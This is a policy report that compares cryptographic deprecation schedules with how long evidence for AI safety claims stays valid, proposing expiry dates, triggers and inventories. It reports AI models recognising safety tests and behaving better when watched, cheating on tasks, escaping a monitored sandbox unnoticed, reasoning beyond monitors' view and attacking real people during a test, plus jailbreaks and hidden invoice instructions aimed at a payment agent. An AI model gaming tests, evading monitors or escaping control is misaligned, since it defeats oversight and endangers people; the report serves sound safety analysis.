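NIST published its final timetable for replacing RSA and elliptic curves on 27 October 2026, and the NSA issued its warning 36 days later. Moody and colleagues had written the timetable with quantum computers in mind. People can watch quantum computers grow and adjust a deadline accordingly, but a mathematical discovery can arrive without visible preparation. When Moody announced the draft in November 2024, Daniel Bernstein replied that he had hoped for a much faster end to using elliptic curves on their own, with hybrids still allowed.

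The December announcements changed some dates and left others alone.

| Systems | Plan before December 2026 | Plan on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's own systems | Several years away | First half of 2027 |
| P-256 keys of CAs in Chrome | No date announced | Rejected from 15 March 2027 |
| Priority systems in the UK | 1 January 2031 | 1 January 2031 |
| RSA and elliptic curves under NIST's general rules | Disallowed after 2035 | Disallowed after 2035, with projections under question |

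The organisations that moved fastest either had seen the evidence or controlled the software they needed to change. A public authority that sets dates for thousands of organisations has to allow for the slowest of them, and it cannot easily justify a new date with evidence it is not allowed to disclose.

The older forecasts also assumed that research would advance at a certain speed. Lenstra and Verheul estimated that speed from 25 years of human progress in factoring, and nobody has a comparable record for AI. The discoveries of 2026 are too few and too recent to provide one, but they show that several results can arrive close together. CIRG mentions another new line of attack on structured lattices, which relies on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how much time certain logic problems require.

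Under Mosca's test, a bank that expected the first quantum attack in 2040 had 14 years, just enough for a four-year migration and records that need ten years of secrecy. If the elliptic curves in its older key exchange are already weak, the time left may be close to zero, and even the fastest migration will not protect sessions that eavesdroppers have already recorded. The bank can still limit the damage by updating its software now to move its remaining connections to the hybrid, without waiting for a new forecast.

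Faster research can shorten an algorithm's life, but it can also build confidence in the algorithm sooner. If AI systems attack ML-KEM for a year and find nothing useful, users may learn as much about its strength as they once did in a decade. That year counts as evidence only if the companies running the systems report the attempts. A retirement date also still has to leave enough time to install the replacement. NIST could respond to faster research by setting earlier dates, or by adding conditions that bring a date forward automatically, such as a confirmed attack below a stated cost. To apply such a condition to a secret attack, NIST would need reviewers whom both the discoverers and the public trust.

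## Where AI safety claims differ from cryptographic ones

Cryptographers can usually estimate the cost of an attack, so they can set a rule to retire an algorithm when that cost falls below a stated level. If the bank wanted a similar rule for its payment agent, it would first have to decide what to measure. Claims about AI systems differ from claims about ciphers in this and several other ways, some much more serious than others.

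### Expert time instead of bits

Nobody can state an AI system's safety in bits. The closest measure is how long experts need to defeat its safeguards, which are meant to stop it from helping with dangerous requests. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that the time needed to defeat safeguards against biological misuse had grown 40-fold between two models released six months apart. It rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI's testers still found a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides safeguards for many kinds of harmful request, in every system they tested.

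A factor of 40 is about 5.3 bits (log₂ 40), which a cipher's designer could exceed by making the key six bits longer. Even that comparison favors AI, because a count of operations is the same for every attacker, whereas expert time depends on the experts, and a team with a better idea might need only minutes. Someone who finds an AES key by brute force also has to start again for the next key, but a universal jailbreak works for anyone who learns of it until the developer blocks it.

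Attack prices are easier to compare. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models. The estimates differ by more than a factor of 100. For the two most resistant models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak that cost less than about $14,000. An attacker with a method the testers had not thought of might find a cheaper one. Even if no cheaper one exists, $14,000 is close to the $11,000 that a SHA-1 collision cost in 2020, three years after browsers had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates.

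Cryptographic figures are less exact than they look. NIST rated SHA-1 at 80 bits when published attacks needed only about 2^63 operations. AI developers also have an advantage over cryptographers, because someone attacking a model on the developer's servers has to send it requests, which the developer may notice and block, while an eavesdropper can work on a recorded message in private for years. A bank could therefore set its limits in hours or dollars instead of bits.

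The lack of a security margin is a bigger problem than the lack of a unit. AES-128 would still be infeasible to break if someone made the best known attack a billion times more efficient. If the cost of a jailbreak fell only tenfold, from $14,000 to $1,400, almost any criminal could afford it.

### Many premises instead of a few

The claim that nobody can read a message encrypted with AES has two main premises: no attacker knows a method much faster than trying every key, and the key is random and secret. A safety case usually has many more. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses eight claims, some with subclaims, to assess the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that Anthropic has considered the important ways harm could occur. Such claims rest on tests,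 experience and judgement, and any of them could turn out to be wrong.

If a conclusion needed eight independent premises, each 95 per cent likely to be true, the chance that all eight held would be 0.95^8, or about 66 per cent. Anthropic's argument is less fragile than that because some of its claims back up others. For example, Anthropic claims that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that even if it had, other measures would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. If, for illustration, the chance of such unnoticed misalignment were 5 per cent and the other measures worked 60 per cent of the time, the remaining risk would be 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 per cent.

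That multiplication is valid only if the two failures are unrelated. A model that could hide its aims from testers might also evade the other measures, much as both halves of a hybrid key exchange fail if they use the same predictable random numbers.

Comparing a safety case with a cipher is not entirely fair, however, because a cipher is only one part of a bank's security. Cryptographic systems mostly fail because of how people build and use them, and claims about how they are built and used are as untidy as claims about AI. For example, Flame's creators got in through a forgotten licensing service, and Kerberoasting works by guessing passwords.

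A correct proof about a program doesn't rule out attacks that use something the proof leaves out, such as the program's running time. Suppose a programmer proves that a login program never accepts a wrong eight-letter password. The program compares one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake, so it takes slightly longer to reject a guess whose first letter is right. An attacker who can measure the delay needs at most 26 guesses per letter, or 208 in total, instead of up to 26^8 (about 209 billion).

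A claim that customers' records will stay secret therefore has about as many doubtful premises as a claim about the payment agent, so most of this difference disappears. However, the bank can largely take AES for granted and concentrate on its passwords, staff and software, but it has no equally reliable component on which to base its AI safety case.

### A system that keeps changing

AES-128 computes the same function in 2026 as it did in 2001, so every failed attack since then is still evidence that it is secure. The payment agent is unlikely to stay the same for nearly that long. If the bank gives it access to customers' email to look for missing invoices, criminals can hide instructions in emails too, and the 20,000 test invoices provide little evidence of how the agent would respond. A new prompt or fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) can also change its behaviour.

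An unchanged model can also do more when given more computing power, so a claim that it cannot do something can become false. AISI reported in 2026 that raising an agent's compute limit in a test changes its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it can solve.

The bank can handle much of this by stating the model version, prompt, tools and computing limit in its claim, and retesting when any of them changes. Cryptographic systems need similar care. Triple DES, for example, became unsafe as people encrypted more data with one key. When a system has a single owner, change mainly adds testing costs, though these are high if the bank has to repeat a large set of tests every few weeks.

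Changes to an AI system can also make it safer, as when developers improve its safeguards. Such improvements are how the time needed to defeat the safeguards could rise 40-fold. The maxim that attacks only get better doesn't account for this because it assumes a fixed target.

### Models that recognise a test

A cipher gives the same output for a given key and message whether an analyst or a bank runs it, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) presents results on this. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

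Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is lower, at 43 per cent, partly because it counts only test transcripts in which awareness of the test, as read from the model's internal workings, was connected to a concrete choice. The figures for three other recent models were between 32 and 36 per cent. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post that cites these figures, criticises the company for giving little idea of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no such awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

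Suppose, as a worst case, that the agent suspects a test in 96 per cent of the 20,000 trials and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 800 trials then show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. With no failures in those 800, the bank can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 270, instead of one in 6,700. To calculate this limit, the bank would need to know how many trials the agent had suspected, and a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

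A model that considers that it might be in a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. In the OpenAI paper *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen found that all six models they studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but describing the test's purpose improved its results if the description was right and worsened them if it was wrong. Some models may therefore fail because they misunderstand what the testers want.

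A small experiment on a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, gave a more worrying result, though its author calls it very tentative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that the model cheated on a task in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

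Bad behaviour in a test remains useful evidence even when good behaviour does not. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends that testers take bad behaviour seriously even if the model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

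Cryptographers have dealt with components that could pass a test and still be unsafe. Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator suspected of containing an NSA back door, could produce numbers that looked random to a tester but were predictable to anyone who knew a secret value. Analysts could, however, study its published formula instead of relying on its output. Researchers have some tools for looking inside AI models, as Anthropic's 43 per cent figure shows, but they cannot yet read a model's intentions from its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

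For claims about misalignment, this is the most important difference. Apollo Research (2026) expects misalignment to become harder to detect as models improve, because a more capable model should be better at concealing that it has recognised a test. Hsu and Arnesen's results are reassuring about those six models on average, but an average cannot rule out that a model behaves well in tests and badly in rare situations outside them.

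### The dispute over the security mindset

Well before these tests, researchers disagreed about whether AI safety should borrow from security. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that AI safety needs a security mindset, the habit of looking for ways a design could fail. Unlike a bridge designer, who has to find one structure that stays up, a cipher designer has to stop every attack an opponent can think of, and cannot be sure of success just because all attacks so far have failed.

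MIRI sees a similar difficulty in AI systems that search for the best way to achieve a goal, because the search may find a method that the designers overlooked. Its main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions to maximise a reward signal. AIXI's inventor, Marcus Hutter, imagined people controlling the agent through its rewards. One of his students pointed out that the agent could get more reward by taking control of the signal.

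MIRI also uses cryptography to warn against complicated safety schemes. The designers of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War, added a reflector that sent each letter back through the wheels. The reflector helped the codebreakers because it prevented any letter from being encrypted as itself, even though it seemed to add more scrambling.

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with computer security in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He argues that most fields are unlike computer security and do well without its mindset. He thinks training an AI system is more like raising a child, which parents do without imagining an opponent who will exploit every mistake. Training usually involves no attacker of the kind a cipher faces. It also acts directly on what the system values, so developers can prevent many bad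 habits by not rewarding bad actions. Pope admits this is not easy, since developers often don't know exactly what their training rewards.

Defenders of the security mindset reply that even if the training data doesn't work against the developers, the trained system might. They think most training goals would produce a system with the wrong aims, and that developers have to look hard for flaws in a goal before training on it. Pope thinks training is likely to produce a much narrower range of systems, closer to human values.

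Whether the security mindset applies depends on the claim. It clearly applies to the payment agent, which has an obvious adversary in the criminal who sends it false invoices, however the agent was trained. For claims about misalignment, it depends on whether the trained system works against the people testing it. Hsu and Arnesen's findings give some support to Pope, and the change in Fable 5.2's cheating supports his opponents. Until better evidence settles this, a developer that assumes an adversary may waste some effort, but one that wrongly assumes there is none could release a dangerous system.

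MIRI sees a limit to the analogy. A cryptographer cannot choose what attackers want, but an AI developer can try to build a system that does not want to cause harm. MIRI considers this the main defence, with barriers around the system as a precaution in case that defence fails.

### How much theory can help

Cryptographers rely on conditional proofs that breaking a scheme would require solving a hard problem, but nobody has shown that making a large AI model misbehave would require solving one. Some AI researchers conclude that theory can do less for deep learning, the training of large neural networks, than it has for cryptography. They point out that experiments have done a great deal to make these networks more capable, while mathematical proofs have done little.

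Others reply that theory guided machine learning for decades, until developers turned away from it because networks trained on large amounts of data performed better. Developers might still build systems with stronger guarantees if they accepted lower performance. RSA also lacks an unconditional proof of security.

Proofs can also cover the ordinary software around a model. The bank's programmers could prove that the confirmation program never releases a payment without a valid confirmation, however clever the agent is. The proof would not stop a criminal from tricking the customer into confirming the wrong payment, but it would leave one fewer premise to test. The weakness of theory is therefore a serious limit on claims about the model itself, but a smaller one for safety cases that rely mainly on controls outside the model.

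### Replacing a failed argument

When researchers found weaknesses in SHA-1, websites could move to SHA-256, which cryptographers had already studied. If the bank loses confidence that its agent will ignore hidden instructions, it can switch to a newer model, but that model may not be more reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, write that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

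When developers can't be confident in a model's intentions, their safety claims usually rely on monitoring, in which another program, often a second AI model, checks what the model does and may stop it. Those claims are also getting weaker. AISI tested whether models could escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models, 凤凰网科技 reports. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, which the figure excludes, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off.

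Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may also miss more. Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. The monitors did catch nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful. But Taylor and colleagues found that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

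Cryptographers have not always had a good successor either, as the long use of Triple DES showed. The bank can also turn its agent off and have employees prepare the payments, as they did before, whereas it could not run its website safely without encryption. The lack of a successor is therefore a modest problem while organisations can still do the work without AI, but it will become more serious if they dismiss the people who know how.

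### Released weights and recorded messages

A bank cannot recall recordings that eavesdroppers made of its old sessions, and a developer cannot recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. In both cases, a later discovery can cause harm that no update will prevent. But a recorded message contains a fixed secret, which usually becomes less valuable with time. If the records in a session had to stay secret until 2036, an eavesdropper who decrypts them in 2040 gains little. A downloaded model can become more dangerous, because someone with a copy can give it new tools and more computing power, or fine-tune it to remove its safeguards.

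In October 2026 AISI published an assessment of whether leaving dangerous material out of the training data makes released models safer. For models that work with proteins, AISI found the method effective and selective, but fine-tuning might still undo it. A safety claim about a released model should therefore cover what a determined user could turn it into, which is much harder to test than the model as published.

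An old model becomes less dangerous in one respect, because criminals gain little from it once better ones are available and defenders have prepared for what it can do. This may take time. AISI found in 2026 that two recent models with downloadable weights were about as good at cybersecurity tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. A safeguard on a closed model may therefore delay access to a dangerous ability by only a few months.

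A developer can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers from every customer at once. Retiring a cryptographic algorithm is usually harder, because it can mean waiting for the owners of old payment terminals to update them. The comparison with recorded messages therefore applies only to models whose weights have been released or stolen. It understates the problem for those models, because any number of people can keep using and changing their copies.

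### A short record on changing models

Analysts have publicly attacked AES-128 for more than 25 years and RSA for nearly fifty. AISI, founded only in 2023, had studied more than 30 leading AI systems by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its testers therefore had only a short time to examine each system.

Some of what testers learn about one model applies to the next. Anthropic uses experience with its earlier models as one reason to think severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. But such evidence can become outdated quickly. Four days before Fable 5.2 was released, peralice published a post about models that often kept cheating even when it was obvious they were in a test.

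Outsiders also have less access to the evidence. Anyone can attack AES and publish the result without permission. When METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the misalignment section of Anthropic's report, its reviewers had only the report to work from. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing. They describe the review as fairly light and expect later ones to take place on different terms. A favourable review under such conditions is some evidence, but much weaker evidence than years of failed public attacks.

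A long record of resisting attack does not guarantee security, as the sudden breaks of Rainbow and SIKE showed. Ordinary users also test AI systems in a way they do not test ciphers, by constantly giving them unexpected tasks and noticing some of the failures. This can quickly produce evidence about common failures, but it helps much less with rare ones, or with a model that behaves well until it has an unusual opportunity to misbehave.

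The short record is a serious weakness today, and time will only partly fix it. If developers replace their models every few months, no single model will ever have a record like that of AES. A longer record will mainly cover the training and testing methods that successive models share, so its value will depend on how similar those models are.

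## Which deprecation practices could be used for AI safety claims

Developers often use tests of an earlier model to argue that its successor is safe, so somebody has to decide when such evidence is too old. NIST sets a date after which agencies may no longer use an ageing algorithm. AI companies and lawmakers have so far relied on regular reviews instead.

### Reviews without expiry dates

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the company's models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. If it finds that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks than those models, it must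 publish one within 30 days. However, old reports do not expire, so if the next one were late, Anthropic would have broken a commitment, but its models could stay in use on the old evidence.

Anthropic came closer to an expiry rule in a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, which covered harmful actions a model might take on its own. The report relied mainly on evidence up to 20 August 2025. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its conclusion also held for future models within a stated scope. A model outside that scope would need a new argument, even if the old one was recent.

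*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers can meet some of their safety duties under the European Union's AI Act. The code is voluntary, as its chairs explain on a website run by the Future of Life Institute. Developers that sign it must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model before putting it on the market and reassess their general safety framework at least every 12 months, according to the law firm BCLP. They must also update a model's report if they have reason to think their case for accepting its risks no longer holds, and update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

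The six-month rule does not apply if the model has not changed. But a new kind of attack can undermine the evidence for an unchanged model, and the developer would then have to update the report only if it noticed the problem.

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year and to publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model. They must also summarize the risks from using their models internally and send the summaries to the state every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule.

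*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes updating safety cases continuously, using methods from the self-driving car industry. The developer writes the safety case in a form that software can check and attaches measurable indicators to its claims. If an indicator crosses a set limit, the software flags the claim and everything that depends on it, and people revise the argument. For the bank's payment agent, one indicator could be the number of unapproved payments the confirmation program stops each week. A sudden rise would show that the agent obeys hidden instructions more often than the bank had claimed.

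*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that AI safety cases should cover a system from the start of development until its retirement, as safety cases do in other safety-critical industries. It criticises AI researchers for concentrating on the decision to release a model. Engineers argue that an aircraft is safe by pointing to the choices they made throughout its development, and testing is only one part of that argument.

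| Rule or proposal | Regular review | What requires an earlier update |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | A much more capable release, or a riskier internal model |
| EU code of practice | Framework every 12 months, reports on the most capable models every 6 | Reason to doubt the case for accepting the risks |
| SB 53 | Framework every 12 months, internal risks every 3 by default | A new or substantially modified model |
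| Dynamic safety cases | Continuous | An indicator crosses its limit |

None of the four sets a date after which a developer may no longer rely on a piece of evidence. The proposals below draw on cryptographic practice to go further. They are this report's own except where a source is cited.

### A status for each kind of evidence

NIST's categories would be fairly easy to adapt, because they do not need a unit of strength. A body such as AISI could list the kinds of evidence that developers use and give each a status for supporting new safety claims. In December 2026 the list might begin like this:

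| Evidence | Proposed status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The current model fails at a dangerous task, even with the best tools and plenty of computing power | Acceptable | The test resembles what a determined user could do |
| An earlier model failed at the same task | Deprecated | The current model may be more capable |
| The model behaves well in a test it may have recognised | Deprecated | It may behave differently in real use |
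| A monitor finds nothing suspicious in the model's written reasoning | Deprecated | Models can now do more without writing down their steps |
| The model states that it would not cause harm | Disallowed | Mythos 5's answers did not match its actions in AISI's simulations |

A test's status has to depend on the claim it is used to support, just as NIST allowed SHA-1 for some uses and banned it for others. For example, if the model recognised that it was being tested, the test would be deprecated as evidence of safety but acceptable as evidence of a problem.

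Anthropic has already treated one of its safety arguments much like a deprecated algorithm, starting work on a second argument while it still accepted the first. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. For this reason, it had already promised, when it released the previous model, to write a sabotage risk report for every future model that was clearly more capable.

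Keeping the list current would be difficult. NIST takes years to revise its own list, and an AI developer can release several models in that time. A list for AI would have to be short enough to revise every few months.

### Expiry dates in a worked example

The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose an evaluation shows that a developer's best model is two capability doublings below a danger threshold, so capability would have to grow fourfold to reach it. If capability doubles every four months, the developer's newest models will reach the threshold in eight months. A regulator could deprecate the evaluation after four months, when half the margin has gone, and disallow it after eight. In general, with a margin of m doublings and a doubling time of T months,

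deprecated after mT/2 months, disallowed after mT months.

If the doubling time halves, so does the time until each date. This may already have happened at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees.

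The estimate is uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's combined index of benchmarks have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers reduces the figure to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true acceleration were nearer 1.3 or 3. The table shows what each of these figures would mean for the example.

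| Pace compared with before | Deprecated after | Disallowed after |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 4 months | 8 months |
| 1.3 times as fast | 3.1 months | 6.2 months |
| Twice as fast | 2 months | 4 months |
| 3 times as fast | 1.3 months | 2.7 months |

A new report every six months would replace the evaluation before it expired at the old pace, but at twice that pace, the evaluation would expire two months before the next report was due. Anthropic's policy would require an earlier analysis only if the company judged a new model significantly more capable or, for an internal model, significantly riskier.

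The example combines two measures. The four-month doubling time comes from METR's earlier work on the length of tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long people take to do them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR based its estimate of the recent acceleration on benchmark scores and on evidence that Anthropic redacted. If a benchmark index starts growing twice as fast, the doubling time of a dangerous ability does not necessarily halve. Newsroom America also reports that models remain weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. A threshold for hacking might therefore need earlier dates than one for planning original research.

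The doubling time may also change after the regulator sets the dates. METR's original estimate was seven months, but *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of newer models, puts it at about 3.5 months. A regulator using the original estimate would have disallowed the evaluation after 14 months, seven months too late. Progress could speed up again. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the acceleration could compound as better models speed up research. If the first doubling took 2 months and the second 1.5, the two-doubling margin would last only 3.5 months.

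The dates apply to evidence that a developer uses to vouch for its newest models. A model with fixed weights does not double in capability every few months, but people can still get more out of it with better tools or more computing power. Evidence about it therefore also needs an expiry date, though probably a later one.

A developer also needs time to replace the evidence. If a new evaluation takes six weeks to run and check, and the old one expires after four months, work on the new one has to start after two and a half months at the latest. Designing a better test takes longer, and AI does not yet help much with that. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff did not consider any of them useful. Developers may therefore have to rely on people to design tests for models that are improving at an increasing rate.

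### Events that force early withdrawal

NIST could disallow an algorithm early if attacks on it became viable, and a bank could adopt similar rules for its payment agent. It might stop relying on its test results if any of the following happened:

- A tester got an unapproved payment past both the agent and the confirmation program.
- Someone demonstrated a way to jailbreak the underlying model for less than $1,000.
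- The bank changed the model, its prompt, its tools or its computing limit.

After each event, the bank would suspend the agent, or limit it to small payments, until the bank had repeated the relevant tests. This suits a system that keeps changing, because the bank does not have to predict when it will change. Someone who does not depend on the money the agent saves should decide whether to suspend it.

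Some events are harder to define. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. The company crosses this threshold if AI automation is plausibly a substantial cause of progress doubling, or of a doubling the company expects. Anthropic must then get an outside review of any Risk Report whose public version omits important information. Anthropic revised the threshold's definition in April and July 2026 and acknowledged that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

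Outsiders had difficulty telling whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, concluded from the published figures that Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, in an amended filing for its share offering, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on expected rather than observed progress. Such a trigger needs a measurement that outsiders can check, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

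Triggers also depend on someone noticing the problem, so a model that hid its aims from testers might not set any off. Expiry dates are a useful backstop because they require new evidence even when nothing seems wrong, although the same tests might miss the problem again.

### Stricter rules for new deployments

If its test results are six months old, the bank might reasonably let the agent keep preparing payments for existing customers but not give it access to their email, because the existing service has a record of real use and a confirmation program that limits the damage. The bank would need a precise definition of a new deployment. Otherwise, it could add one customer or one tool at a time and never run the tests again.

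NIST's "legacy use" is a poor model for the existing service because it covers only data that is already protected. An AI agent keeps taking new actions, so continuing to use it is more like encrypting new files with a deprecated cipher, and suspending it prevents harm. Legacy use is a better model for work the agent has already finished, such as old payment records, which the bank can keep and check before relying on them.

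Companies also use models internally before releasing them. If stricter rules applied only to public releases, a developer could rely on old evidence while a new model wrote much of the developer's code. Anthropic's policy covers riskier internal models, but the 30 days it allows for an analysis begin only when the company decides that a model is riskier, and by then the model may have been in use for weeks.

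### A public record of attacks

Cryptographers can track improvements in attacks on AES or SHA-1 because they have published the work required for each number of rounds or steps. A similar record for an AI system would list each serious attempt to defeat its safeguards, with the model version, tools, hours spent, cost and result. It would include failed attempts, as CIRG has requested for AI attacks on cryptography. Publishing the cost and hours would be enough to show a trend, and testers could share the method privately with the developer.

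FAR.AI's leaderboard and AISI's measurements of expert time already provide parts of this. To make results comparable, testers would have to repeat some attacks on each new model and add new ones as they find them. If the cost of a successful jailbreak fell from $14,000 to $3,000 over three successive models, buyers would have a warning even if no single result looked alarming.

The record would be most useful for safeguards against misuse, where outside experts can do roughly what a criminal would do. It would be less informative about misalignment, because a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would build up a good record without being safe. Measuring capability is also becoming more difficult, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the title of a November post, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A test that every model passes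 can no longer show how far a model is from a threshold, and Bot Mutiny notes that models increasingly score near the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks.

### An inventory of claims and evidence

The bank could list each claim about its payment agent beside the evidence for it, much as an organisation lists where it uses each algorithm.

| Claim | Evidence | Test again when |
|---|---|---|
| The agent rarely obeys hidden instructions | 20,000 test invoices | The model, prompt or tools change, or a new attack appears |
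| The confirmation program releases nothing without approval | A proof about the program's code | The program changes |
| Customers notice a false payment on the telephone | A trial with real customers | Criminals use a new kind of false invoice |

If researchers then published a new way to hide instructions, the bank would know at once that it had to repeat the first test but could keep the proof. An inventory does not need a unit of safety or a forecast, and it is as useful for a changing system as for a fixed one.

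Part of Anthropic's case on automated research in a February report relied on a survey about how people used its model. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. If other claims also relied on the survey, an inventory would show which ones to reopen.

The list should also show where each safeguard runs. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on chats with contractors until April 2026. Evidence that a filter works does not apply to conversations that never pass through it. Such a list would have helped only if it had included the contractors' access.

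An inventory cannot show that the argument as a whole is sound. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting a safety case into separate parts, because decisions at one stage of development affect the others. The bank's first and third claims could fail together, for example, if a convincing invoice fooled both the agent and the customer.

### Removing weak fallbacks

If the payment agent switches to an older model whenever the newest one is busy, a criminal could flood the service with requests and then send an invoice containing instructions that only the older model would follow. This would be an AI version of a downgrade attack, and testing only the newest model would not reveal it. The bank could delay payments until the newest model is available, or test every fallback as thoroughly as the main model.

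A developer could close the same gap by withdrawing older models with weaker safeguards from its own servers. It would first have to find out which customers still used them and give those customers time to move, as browser makers did with SHA-1. It could not withdraw copies of models whose weights people have downloaded.

However, an older fallback is not always less safe. An old model may be easier to jailbreak but unable to do much harm, and preparing payments by hand is slow but safe from hidden instructions aimed at AI. A rule should therefore target fallbacks whose safeguards are too weak for what they can do, whatever their age. The bank should also keep enough trained staff to prepare payments without the agent. Otherwise, it will be reluctant to switch the agent off when the evidence for the agent's safety expires.

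### Who could enforce retirement?

Certificate authorities kept selling SHA-1 certificates because their rivals did, and AI developers face a similar problem. Anthropic argues in its policy that if one developer paused to improve safety while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It recommends that third parties decide which developers must present safety arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Browser makers solved the problem for certificates because a few companies could make every website comply, and their software could automatically check a certificate's hash function and expiry date.

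Regulators have the broadest authority. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. California can fine developers that break SB 53, but the law gives it no power to withdraw a model. Neither law makes old evidence expire, so a regulator would have to show that a particular safety case was inadequate. An expiry date would shift the burden of proof to the developer, which would need new evidence to keep the model in use.

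Cloud providers are technically the most similar to browsers, because they could refuse to run a model that lacks current evidence. But they earn money from running models, and the largest also develop their own or invest in companies that do. Such a conflict of interest does not always prevent action. Google, for example, will reject P-256 keys in Chrome although its own certificate authority issued most of the affected certificates. A cloud provider would also need someone to judge the evidence, whereas a browser only has to read a date and the name of an algorithm.

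Large buyers could start soonest. The NSA sets a date after which new equipment for national security systems must support certain algorithms, and a bank could likewise refuse to buy a payment agent whose last independent test was more than four months old. If several large banks used the same wording, suppliers would have reason to meet it for all their customers. This would work for fraud and data leaks, which cost the buyer money, but it would do less about biological weapons, because most of the victims would never have bought the product.

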